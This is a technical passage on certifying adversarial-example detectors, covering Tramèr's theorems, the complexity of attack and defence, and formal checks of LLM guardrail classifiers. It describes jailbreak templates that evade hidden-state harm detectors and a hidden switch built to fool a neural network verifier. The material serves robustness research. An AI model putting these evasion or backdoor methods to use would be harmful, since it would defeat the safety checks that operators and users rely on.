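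Interval bounds take little compute, so they can be used to train much larger networks. Gowal and colleagues' largest design has several hundred times as many parameters as Joosse's classifier and detector together. Today's solvers can also handle some queries about large networks, but their success still depends heavily on how the network was trained. Melis and colleagues tried α,β-CROWN on the networks that guided their training, which had learned from attacked images without interval bounds. For every data set and perturbation limit they used, it could not verify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. Training a network to be certifiable does reduce its accuracy, at least on photographs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the guiding network was correct on 73.6% of unaltered images, about 20 percentage points more than the network they could certify.

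### One detector, two verdicts

Abstain-class training does not include the false positive query. If the network abstains on an altered image that it would otherwise have classified correctly, the abstention counts as a success in the certified score but as a close false positive in Joosse's evaluation.

In the two-input example, the right class scores 0.1 and the wrong class scores h. Suppose we add an abstain class that scores h + 0.02. Its score is always higher than the wrong class's, so the network meets the certified condition at every distance limit. At the normal input, h is 0.05 and the abstain class scores 0.07, so the network still chooses the right class. At (0.52, 0.43), h is 0.09 and the abstain class scores 0.11, so the network abstains even though the right class scores higher than the wrong one.

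With a distance limit of 0.02, this network gets a perfect score in the certified evaluation. Joosse's evaluation finds no close false negative but finds a close false positive. The original classifier makes no mistakes in this box, so the abstain class prevents no errors there and only adds refusals. In the extreme case, a network that labels every test image correctly but abstains after the slightest change would score 100% on both of the usual measures, even though every image would have a close false positive.

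The more useful verdict depends on where the altered images come from. When pixels have been changed by 16/255 to mislead the classifier, there is good reason to abstain. But a change of 0.002 is smaller than one grey level in an ordinary image file, and a camera could easily produce it by accident, so a detector that flags such images will also raise false alarms in normal use.

A solver can measure both false positives and false negatives on a network with an abstain class. To find a false positive, it searches for an input where the abstain class scores highest and the right class scores second. The results would show how much of a high certified score comes from correct labels and how much from unnecessary refusals.

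## What theorems say about how hard detection is

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved a limit on how much easier it is to detect an altered image than to classify it. A detector doesn't have to work out what the original showed, but anyone who has a detector that works up to some distance can build a classifier that works up to half that distance. The reverse is also true. Both constructions may need an impractical amount of computing time.

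### Robust risk and robust risk with detection

Let f be an ordinary classifier and g a classifier combined with a detector. If the detector passes the input, g returns the classifier's label. If the detector flags it, g returns "reject". For a normal image x with the right label y, drawn at random, Tramèr defines three quantities:

- The risk is the probability that the program fails to return y for x.
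- The robust risk of f at distance ε is the probability that f gives a wrong label to at least one input within ε of x.
- The robust risk with detection of g at distance ε is the probability that g fails to return y for x itself, or returns a wrong label for at least one input within ε of x.

In symbols, with d for distance and P for probability:

R_ε(f) = P[f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε]

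D_ε(g) = P[g(x) ≠ y, or g(x′) ∉ {y, reject} for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε]

Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk.

Rejecting an unaltered image counts as a failure, so a program that rejects everything has the worst possible score. Rejecting an altered image never counts as a failure, even if the classifier would have labelled it correctly. The definition therefore matches the abstain-class certificate, except that it also requires the network to label the unaltered image correctly. Compared with Joosse's queries, the definition counts every close false negative but counts false positives only at distance zero.

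### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose g has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr builds a classifier f from it that labels an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g returns a label, return that label.
2. If g rejects x̂, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that g does not reject, and return g's label for x′.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

The robust risk of f at distance ε/2 is at most β. To see why, take any normal image x on which g succeeds at distance ε, and any x̂ within ε/2 of x. If g returns a label for x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g doesn't reject it. The search may find some other input x′ instead. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

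d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Since x′ is within ε of x, g either rejects x′ or labels it correctly. The search accepts only inputs that g does not reject, so the label is right. The new classifier also does at least as well as g on unaltered images, because it copies every label that g gives.

In the two-input example, suppose the detector g flags inputs with h between 0.1 and 0.2. With a distance limit of 0.06, h is at most 0.17, so the detector catches every error. The original classifier gets (0.53, 0.42) wrong, since h is 0.11 there. Because g rejects this input, the new classifier searches within 0.03 of it. It might find (0.52, 0.43), where h is 0.09, and return the right class.

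Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, changing one or two digits produces an invalid message such as 011, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid message, so the code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

Images have a similar geometry. A classifier's distance limit must stay below half the distance between two normal images with different labels. A detector can reject the image halfway between them, so its limit can be almost the full distance.

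The theorem also extends some known limits on classifiers to detectors. For certain tasks, researchers have proved that no classifier can be both accurate on unaltered inputs and robust at distance ε. The theorem then implies that no classifier with a detector can be both accurate and robust at 2ε on those tasks. (Tramèr's text gives this distance as ε/2, but the theorem yields 2ε.) Proofs that robust classifiers take too long to train do not extend to detectors, because the theorem's construction is not guaranteed to be fast.

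### From a classifier to a detector

For the converse, suppose a classifier f has robust risk β at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, g searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that f labels differently from x̂. If one exists, g rejects x̂. Otherwise, it returns f's label for x̂. The robust risk with detection of g at distance ε is then at most β.

The proof starts with a normal image x for which f is right everywhere within ε/2, and an altered image x̂ within ε of x that f gets wrong. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so f labels it correctly. Its label therefore differs from the one f gives x̂, and g rejects x̂.

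This is the run-time check from the previous section with half the search distance. Half is enough if f is right everywhere within ε/2 of the original image, not just on the image itself. In the two-input example, searching within 0.02 flags every input where x₁ − x₂ is between 0.06 and 0.14. An attacker with a limit of 0.04 can raise this difference to at most 0.13, so the check catches every error the attacker can cause.

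g is less accurate than f on unaltered images. It labels an unaltered image correctly only if f is right everywhere within ε/2 of it, so g's accuracy on these images equals f's robust accuracy at ε/2. One MNIST classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested with exact search was right on 98.11% of unaltered images and robust on 95.62% at a limit of 0.1. A detector built from it would work up to 0.2 but would label only 95.62% of unaltered images correctly. The loss is much larger on harder data. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* uses a classifier with a known Lipschitz bound, and its detector rejected 10.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean limit of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0.

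Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove a related trade-off for classifiers with two classes and a fixed decision boundary. If the classifier abstains on a larger region, it makes fewer errors on altered inputs but more on unaltered ones, where abstaining counts as an error. This is because the added region contains some altered inputs that the classifier got wrong and some unaltered ones that it got right. A classifier with a better boundary could still make fewer errors of both kinds.

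Tramèr states both theorems for any metric, a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality and a few other rules. The first theorem holds for every metric, but the second also needs a midpoint to exist between two images. Real-valued images always have one under L-infinity, L1 or Euclidean distance. 8-bit images may not, because there is no grey level between two neighbouring ones.

Neither theorem covers adversarial patches, where the attacker can change everything inside a small area, such as a sticker. Patch size is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. Changing a 5 by 5 square in one corner of an MNIST image and then another in the opposite corner takes two patches of 25 pixels each, but a single patch that made both changes would have to cover all 784 pixels.

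### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the first theorem to check whether published results for 14 detectors were plausible. A claim about a detector at distance ε implies a claim about a classifier at ε/2, and researchers know much more about how well classifiers do. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr added the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the classifier's error rate on unaltered images to get an upper limit on the robust risk. The sum may count an image twice, so it can only understate the robustness the paper claimed.

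The table gives some of the results. "Best classifier" means the most robust one Tramèr knew of, tested with strong attacks.

| Data and distance | Detector's limit | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Half the limit | Best classifier's robust accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Euclidean | 4.2 | 99% | 2.1 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 2.7 | 43% | 1.35 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 2.9 | 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
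| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 66% | 4/255 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 26/255 | 80% | 13/255 | 44% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 10/255 | 76% | 5/255 | 30% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 26/255 | 7% | 13/255 | 5% |

The third row is a detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019. If it really has a robust accuracy of 75% at 2.9, the first construction turns it into a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Either the detector implied a large, unrecognized advance in classification, or stronger attacks would defeat it.

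Of the 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than the best known. Tramèr calls the implied classifiers far better, which is true of most, although the margin in the last row is only two percentage points. The main reason for these results is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. Some used adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. One detector supposedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST within a Euclidean distance of 8.9, with up to 20% false positives. But this limit is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could usually submit a normal picture of another digit.

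A detector can pass this check and still be weak. Roth and colleagues' claim in the fourth row implied nothing extraordinary, but Marro and Lombardi note that other researchers later fooled the detector too.

Newer results do little to make the 75% claim more believable. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 44.3% at a Euclidean distance of 0.75 and 12.5% at 2.0, so the figure at 1.45 lies between them. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, so the classifier may do better, but 75% is still far above both figures.

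Some recent claims are much more modest. The CIFAR-10 detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* caught at least 99% of PGD attacks at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 when the classifier was trained on attacked images. It also rejected 32.2% of unaltered images, so its robust accuracy with detection was at most 67.8%. The classifier this implies at a distance of 0.25 would be unremarkable, since Tramèr's survey includes one with 66% robust accuracy at 0.85. With an ordinarily trained classifier, the same detector rejected 93.6% of unaltered images. This fits the second theorem, that a more robust classifier makes a better detector.

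### Certified detectors

The two theorems also predict how certified detectors and classifiers should compare. Tramèr found that, on CIFAR-10, the abstain-class network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues closely matched a certified classifier without an abstain class.

| Detector's limit | Certified with detection | Half the limit | Certified without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
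| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

Later work changes this comparison little. The network with several abstain classes by Baharlouei and colleagues labels only 33.8% of unaltered images correctly, so by Tramèr's definition its robust accuracy with detection at 16/255 is at most 33.8%. In 2026, Melis and colleagues certified a robust accuracy of 35.8% at 8/255 without detection, about two percentage points above that bound.

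The comparison between 8/255 and 4/255 is harder to update because recent work on certified training usually tests CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, as Melis and colleagues did, and doesn't give a new figure at 4/255. At 8/255, using several abstain classes raised the certified figure from 37% to 42.5%.

For certificates based on random noise, a reject option has so far fallen well short of doubling the distance. In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024), it increased the change needed to cause a wrong answer on CIFAR-10 by up to 20.93%.

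Tramèr warns against reading too much into the certified match. With unlimited time, an exhaustive search could certify any robust classifier, so a slow method might well certify more images than today's fast ones. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that networks trained on attacked images, which verifiers still struggle to certify, resist attacks better than certified networks.

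Attack tests suggest that detectors have a lot of room to improve. The best classifier in Tramèr's survey had a robust accuracy of 79% at 4/255. If that figure is right, the second construction gives a slow detector with the same robust accuracy at 8/255. Baharlouei and colleagues trained a network with several abstain classes to be easy to certify, and at 8/255 PGD failed against it on only about 40% of images.

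### Does unlimited computing time help?

A designer could accept the first theorem and still defend a surprising detector by arguing that slow classifiers, like the one the theorem implies, may be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this because a shortage of training data seems to be the main obstacle to robustness. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images can already make a classifier 100% robust on the training set, yet it does much worse on new images. The theorem's construction adds no training data, and it uses its extra computing time only when labelling an input, which probably helps less than unlimited training time.

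A newer theorem gives the designer some support. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input is provably stronger than any defender who publishes a fixed model. The result depends on cryptographic assumptions and concerns a generative task in which an input can have many valid answers and attacks aren't limited to small changes. It shows that extra computation at run time can help in principle, but not that it helps with photographs. There is no proof either way for ordinary image classification, so Tramèr's check can justify testing a detector harder but can't prove that the detector fails.

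### How hard are attack and defence?

Marro and Lombardi compared the computing time that attackers and defenders need in the worst case. An attacker has to answer one question about a classifier f and an image x:

Is there an x′ within ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)?

This problem has been proved NP-complete for ReLU classifiers, which means a solution may be slow to find but is quick to check. The proof extends an earlier result by Katz and colleagues specifically to adversarial attacks.

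Someone who wants to train a robust classifier faces a different question, where θ stands for the network's weights and biases:

Is there a θ such that, for every x′ within ε of x, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x)?

Checking a proposed θ means proving that no adversarial example exists, which can itself take a very long search. Deciding whether some θ makes the network robust is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes in which each level adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". NP is the first level, and most computer scientists believe that the second is strictly harder, though nobody has proved it. A network that always gives the same answer would be robust, so the theorem allows restrictions on which weights count as valid. With such restrictions, the problem is this hard even for a single image.

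Run-time checking reverses the positions. Counter-Attack, the defence that attacks each incoming input, only has to solve the first problem. An attacker with a larger limit ε′ has to solve a problem of the second kind:

Is there an x′ within ε′ of x such that f gives the same wrong label to x′ and every x″ within ε of x′?

Marro and Lombardi proved that this is also complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. They showed that no defence can have a larger advantage, because attacking a program is at most one level harder than running it. Attacking a detector that runs in polynomial time is therefore no harder than NP.

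Marro and Lombardi suggest that the difference in difficulty between attack and training helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defences. The explanation is plausible, but the theorems cover only the worst case, and the proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles. Attacking is also hard in the worst case, yet attacks on real networks often succeed quickly. They also mention simpler reasons. An attacker can study the finished defence and needs to fool it on only one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy.

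### What the theorems mean for a solver's verdict

Tramèr's proofs apply to each image separately, so they also apply to a solver's answer about a single box. Suppose a solver proves that there is no false negative within 0.002 of a normal image, and the classifier and detector handle the image itself correctly. The first construction then gives a classifier that is right everywhere within 0.001 of that image. This is a modest result, since most of the ordinary MNIST classifiers that Bosman and colleagues examined had no errors even within 0.002 of the images tested. The same proof at a limit of 0.6 for 92% of images would imply a classifier as robust as the one that Gowal and colleagues certified at 0.3.

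Joosse's most accurate detector shows what a solver can add to Tramèr's check. The detector made almost no mistakes on the FGSM test set. If that result held for all attacks, its robust accuracy with detection would be about 95.7%, the classifier's own accuracy, at a limit of 0.1. That would imply a classifier with 95.7% robust accuracy at 0.05. Gowal and colleagues certified a higher accuracy at 0.1, so Tramèr's check would not have made the claim look suspicious. But the solver reported a close false negative for every image examined. If those false negatives are real, the detector's robust accuracy on these images is zero, even at a limit of 0.002.

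A solver can also carry out the slow step in Tramèr's first construction, which is finding an input within ε/2 that the detector passes. This query is simpler than the false negative query because the classifier's label doesn't matter. On networks as small as Joosse's, a researcher could therefore run the "inefficient" classifier and attack it at ε/2. If the attack succeeds on an image that the detector labels correctly when unaltered, the first theorem guarantees that the detector has a false negative within ε of that image.

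Verifying a detector that runs an exact search is much harder. For the false negative queries described earlier, the solver only has to decide whether suitable pixel values exist. For a detector like Counter-Attack, passing x′ means that every input near x′ has the same label, so the query would also contain a "for every" condition. The defender can rely on the theorem instead of the query within the detector's stated limit, but beyond it the solver has the same second-level problem as the attacker.

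## Verifying detectors of harmful text

Companies that offer language models often screen prompts with a guardrail classifier, a model that scores each prompt for harmful content and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Guardrails detect harmful requests instead of altered images, and their false negatives are the harmful prompts they let through. Developers mostly test guardrails by red-teaming, which means trying to get harmful prompts past them. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead used a mathematical check that covers whole regions of possible inputs. Every guardrail they tested failed, but the significance of this result depends on how they chose the regions.

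### Why the image method doesn't carry over

The image queries rely on a distance so small that the right label can't change within it. Text has no such distance, because a prompt consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. A tester can count edits instead, but adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning.

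Guarantees based on edit counts are also still small. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certified text classifiers against inserted, deleted and replaced characters. In a collection of news articles sorted by topic, 38.80% kept the right label under any single edit, and 13.93% under any two. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which are simpler than the transformers behind language models.

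A box doesn't help when an attacker may replace any character. Text classifiers represent each character or word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the box at each position would have to contain the embeddings of the whole alphabet. The full box would then contain every text of that length, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same label. Earlier researchers mostly avoided this problem by allowing only swaps from short lists of synonyms.

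Transformers are also hard for solvers to verify. Their attention layers compute how much each token draws on the others by multiplying two values that both depend on the input, then applying softmax. Ataei (2026) proved in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that finding the worst case over a box is NP-hard even for one attention head reading two tokens, because of the products rather than the softmax. If the attacker can only choose from a list of token substitutions, the exact worst case for a single head is easy to compute.

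Verifiers for complete transformers have so far handled only small models. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe the field as at a very early stage. They tested models of up to six layers that judge whether a review is positive, and let one word's embedding vary at a time. Their method certified distances up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by the previous best method, but its bounds are still approximate.

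### Drawing a region around known examples

Kezins and colleagues avoid both problems by verifying only the guardrail's last step. The transformer turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the last hidden state. A small final layer, the classification head, then turns this list into a score between 0 and 1. Prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so a region around the hidden states of known harmful prompts can represent harmful prompts in general, much as the box around an image represents the images that look the same.

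The idea was adapted from earlier work on whole sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, were the first to use a complete SMT-based verifier, Marabou, on text. They represented each sentence as 30 numbers and trained small ReLU networks to recognise medical queries and questions such as "Are you a robot?". They then drew boxes around sentences the network should recognise and used Marabou to check whether it recognised every point inside. To make the boxes fit more tightly, they rotated them to align with the directions in which the sentences varied most.

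Their results for medical queries show how the choice of region affects the answer. The verifier in this table is ERAN, which uses a form of bound propagation.

| Region | Boxes verified | Reworded queries inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box around all the medical queries, trimmed to exclude others | 0% | 37% |
| A tiny cube around each query | 98% | 0.1% |
| A box around each query and several reworded versions of it | 50% | 29% |

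The tiny cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no sentences that anyone would write. Boxes built from reworded sentences are a better compromise. Marabou, which is more exact than ERAN, verified 62% of these boxes, more than ERAN could. On the robot questions, boxes built this way contained 48% of the reworded sentences, but Marabou could verify only 12% of the boxes.

### The closed-form check

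Casadio and colleagues needed a solver because their networks had a hidden layer. The head that Kezins and colleagues verify has none. It computes a weighted sum z of the hidden state's numbers and passes it through the sigmoid function σ:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

score = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Sigmoid always rises with z, so the lowest score in a box occurs where z is lowest. Each number xᵢ can vary between its limits lᵢ and uᵢ independently of the others, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the separate minimums:

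z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the guardrail flags every point in the box. For a rotated box, the program applies the same rotation to the weights, which leaves all scores unchanged.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and four known harmful prompts lie at (1, 0), (3, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The box around them spans x₁ from 1 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1. Let the weights be 2 and −1, b be −1.5, and the threshold be 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0.

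- The smallest value of 2x₁ is 2, at x₁ = 1.
- The smallest value of −x₂ is −1, at x₂ = 1.
- z_min is therefore 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which gives a score of about 0.38.

The corner (1, 1) scores below the threshold, so the box contains a point that the guardrail would pass. If x₂ were capped at 0.4, z_min would be 0.1 and the guardrail would flag the whole box.

This takes a few operations per number and no search, but Kezins and colleagues still use a solver's terms for the result. They report SAT if the box contains a point that the guardrail lets through, and UNSAT if it doesn't.

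### Three guardrails

They trained their own guardrails from three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the regions from 10,000 harmful records in Toxigen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. They tried one box around all the records and several smaller boxes around clusters of similar records.

They also used two thresholds, both set on 100 harmful and 100 benign test records. The "optimal" threshold gives the best balance between catching harmful records and raising false alarms. The "pessimistic" threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful records. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same. The coverage figures come from a probabilistic version of the check, explained below.

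| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Harmful test records caught | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Single box | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Several boxes | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Coverage at optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Coverage at pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

The checks on the boxes also returned SAT at the pessimistic thresholds. Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the guardrails offers a strict guarantee over harmful content.

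To test how well the boxes represent harmful content, the researchers rebuilt them from 9,900 of the harmful records and checked how many of the other 100 fell inside. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the held-out records, but Llama's contained only 23%. The researchers attribute this to Llama's harmful prompts being spread over a much wider area.

The number of dimensions may explain much of the difference. GPT-2's hidden state has 768 dimensions and Llama's has 4,096. A new record falls outside the box in a given dimension only if its value is above the highest or below the lowest of 9,900 earlier values, which has a chance of about 1 in 5,000. If the dimensions were independent, a new record would fall inside the box about 86% of the time for GPT-2 and only 44% for Llama, even if both models' records were equally spread out.

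The GPT-2 box has the opposite fault, since it also contains benign prompts. Its reported precision of 56% means that it contained between 44 and 65 of the 100 benign test records, depending on the definition of precision. The solver could return UNSAT only if the guardrail flagged all of them, so a SAT result for this box is partly what a good guardrail should produce.

### What SAT means for a guardrail

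In the two-number example, the guardrail flags all four known prompts, whose lowest score is 0.62. The solver returns SAT for the box only because one corner combines the lowest x₁, from one prompt, with the highest x₂, from another, and perhaps no prompt has that hidden state.

The problem grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose 768 axes vary independently and contribute equally to z. Among 10,000 prompts, each axis will range almost four standard deviations to either side of its average, and the lowest z of any prompt will also be about four standard deviations below average. The worst corner of the box combines all 768 extremes, so its z would be more than 100 standard deviations below average. The solver can therefore return SAT on a box like this even when the guardrail is very good.

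Kezins and colleagues can't turn such a corner back into text, because the hidden state compresses the whole prompt into one list of numbers. For images, by contrast, a solver returns pixel values that anyone can test.

Kezins and colleagues therefore looked for evidence in the prompts themselves by running the guardrails on all 10,000 records. The minimum scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all far below even the pessimistic thresholds. One low-scoring example is a list of sexist stereotypes. The researchers see these scores as confirmation that the SAT answers aren't just a product of oversized boxes.

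The misses appear to be real, but they make the single-box check unnecessary. That box contains every record used to build it, so one record below the threshold guarantees SAT, and ordinary testing would have found that record. The smaller boxes might not contain these records, because the clustering method can leave outliers out. For those boxes, SAT could come from real misses or from corners that contain no records. Kezins and colleagues report one answer for each set of boxes, which doesn't show how many boxes failed.

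A tighter region wouldn't make a SAT answer more informative. The tightest convex region around a set of points is the shape a rubber sheet stretched around them would take. Because z is a weighted sum, its lowest value in that region occurs at one of the original points, so the check would only return the lowest score among the known prompts. Any further counterexample has to come from outside the region, where there are no known harmful prompts.

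An UNSAT answer would be more useful because it would also cover unseen prompts, but only those whose hidden states fall inside the box. Attackers can try to reword a request so that its hidden state falls outside it. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), detectors that read the final token's hidden state caught most plain harmful requests but missed many of the same requests inside jailbreak templates, which are wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards. The guarantee would also not cover categories of harm missing from the original records, such as weapons or self-harm.

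The formula also needs a linear head that reads a single vector. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), recent production monitors combine the hidden states of many tokens. The check would still work if a monitor averaged them, but not if it combined them in a more complicated way. The check could also use regions with other flat-sided shapes. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that learns such a region of safe hidden states, but uses it to steer a model's answers rather than to verify a detector.

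### Coverage from bell curves

The probabilistic check replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clouds fitted to the 10,000 hidden states. A weighted sum of the numbers in such a cloud follows an ordinary bell curve, so the share of cloud k above the threshold τ has a simple formula:

1 − Φ((ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − mₖ) / sₖ)

Here mₖ and sₖ are the average and standard deviation of z in the cloud, Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and the logarithm converts the threshold from a score to a value of z. The coverage is the average of these shares, weighted by the size of each cloud.

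This avoids the extreme corners because the clouds give them almost no weight. But it is an estimate from a fitted model and guarantees nothing about any particular prompt. BERT's coverage at the pessimistic threshold of 0.13 rounds to 100%, although one of the records used to fit the cloud scored 0.070.

For BERT, Kezins and colleagues used a single cloud, whose average and spread of z are those of the 10,000 records. The 55% coverage is therefore the share of a bell curve, fitted to the guardrail's own outputs, that lies above the threshold. But BERT caught 86% of the 100 harmful test records at the same threshold. Either the bell curve fits badly, or the test records aren't typical of the 10,000. Counting how many of the 10,000 score above 0.48 would show which, and would give the true share without the bell curve.

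The GPT-2 guardrail also has higher coverage than the Llama one (90% versus 80%), although it labelled fewer test records correctly (80% versus 98.5%). Llama's hidden state has too many dimensions for a full fit to 10,000 points, so its clouds leave out how the numbers vary together, which can make the estimated spread of z too large or too small.

### Guarantees about the words themselves

Other researchers have kept the guarantee on the text by using smaller models or considering narrower attacks. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, verified a complete detector of toxic comments, a three-block transformer with 95% test accuracy. They first trained the embeddings so that similar toxic words lay close together. For each sentence, they then searched for the largest distance within which they could prove that the label stays the same, and certified the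 sentence if this distance covered the 50 nearest neighbours of the common toxic words. They certified half of the 50 test sentences.

This makes the distance limit meaningful for text, but its meaning depends on the word lists. The toxic terms and their neighbours include "gay" and "bi", so a detector can also be certified for treating harmless words as slurs. Chen and colleagues left out BERT because it was too hard to verify, although it is the smallest kind of model that Kezins and colleagues tested.

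Randomised smoothing works with larger models because it only has to run them. It takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of a text and calculates how many changes an attacker would need to overturn the result. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletions to certify text classifiers against a limited number of edits, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies smoothing to certify a safety classifier against a limited number of changed tokens. A paraphrase can exceed either limit without changing the request. The certificate for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters change, but *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this is rarely true in practice.

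OECD's *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* lists erase-and-check as the first defence of its kind with a verifiable guarantee. The method needs no measure of meaning. To counter attacks that add tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, it removes tokens from the end one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the method blocks the whole prompt. When the added string is no longer than the number of tokens removed, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt, so the attack can't succeed if the filter catches that prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover a request that the attacker has reworded.

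## Whether a solver's answer can be trusted

When a solver reports that a false negative query is unsatisfiable, it answers a question about a list of equations, but an operator wants to know whether the detector running on a server will catch every misclassified input near an image. The solver's answer may not hold for that detector because the verifier may contain a mistake, the equations use exact real numbers while computers round, and the equations may describe a slightly different system from the one that runs.

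### Faults in the verifier

Verifiers round too, and this can hide a large error. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks to make MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, give wrong answers. The networks contain a neuron that adds a large number such as 10¹⁷, subtracts it and adds 1. The result should be 1, but the standard 64-bit format holds only about 16 digits, so an optimiser that adds the 1 before subtracting the large number loses the 1 and gets 0. Someone running the network can add the 1 last and get the correct result of 1.

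They used this neuron as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the classifier changes its answer to the next digit. An attacker with a distance limit of 0.1 can always brighten that pixel enough, so every test image was vulnerable. MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% were vulnerable, the same figure it gave for the classifier without the switch.

Changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion defeats this trick, because the two huge numbers no longer cancel. In about half of cases, the change permanently disables the switch. In a network where the switch still worked, MIPVerify found the problem for 98.3% of the test images. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible. Such attacks matter mainly to operators who buy a detector from a supplier they don't trust.

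Ordinary programming mistakes are harder to notice, because on a difficult query nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query in a set about vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample to contradict these proofs, which later turned out to be unsound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on queries with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs by a narrow margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept 206 of these planted errors. PGD found none of them in 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and neither did a second set of attacks. Any verifier that reports a proof for a query containing one of these errors is wrong. The 2025 competition included a set of such queries.

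*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) instead constructs 225 queries whose boxes contain no errors, so any verifier that reports a counterexample is wrong. In one design, two ReLUs have inputs that always add up to the same positive number. At least one must therefore be active, but a verifier that bounds each separately also has to consider the case where both are inactive. In another design, an optimiser calculates the distance to the nearest error, and the query uses a limit just below that distance, such as 99.9% of it.

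| Verifier | False proofs on 206 planted errors (Zhou and colleagues) | False counterexamples on 225 robust queries (Troxell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7 or 10, depending on how it splits | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 or 10, depending on how it splits | 2 |
| Marabou | 29 (2023 version), 0 (2024 version) | 5 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | Not tested | 1 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made their false proofs for the same reason. Both use a library that assumed that each patch in an average-pooling layer starts where the previous one ends. When the patches were arranged differently, the library computed wrong limits without a warning. Its developers have since fixed this. Until then, an operator who checked one tool against the other would have had two matching proofs and one shared mistake. Zhou and colleagues could not find the exact cause of Marabou's false proofs. Its developers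 suspect the connection to Gurobi.

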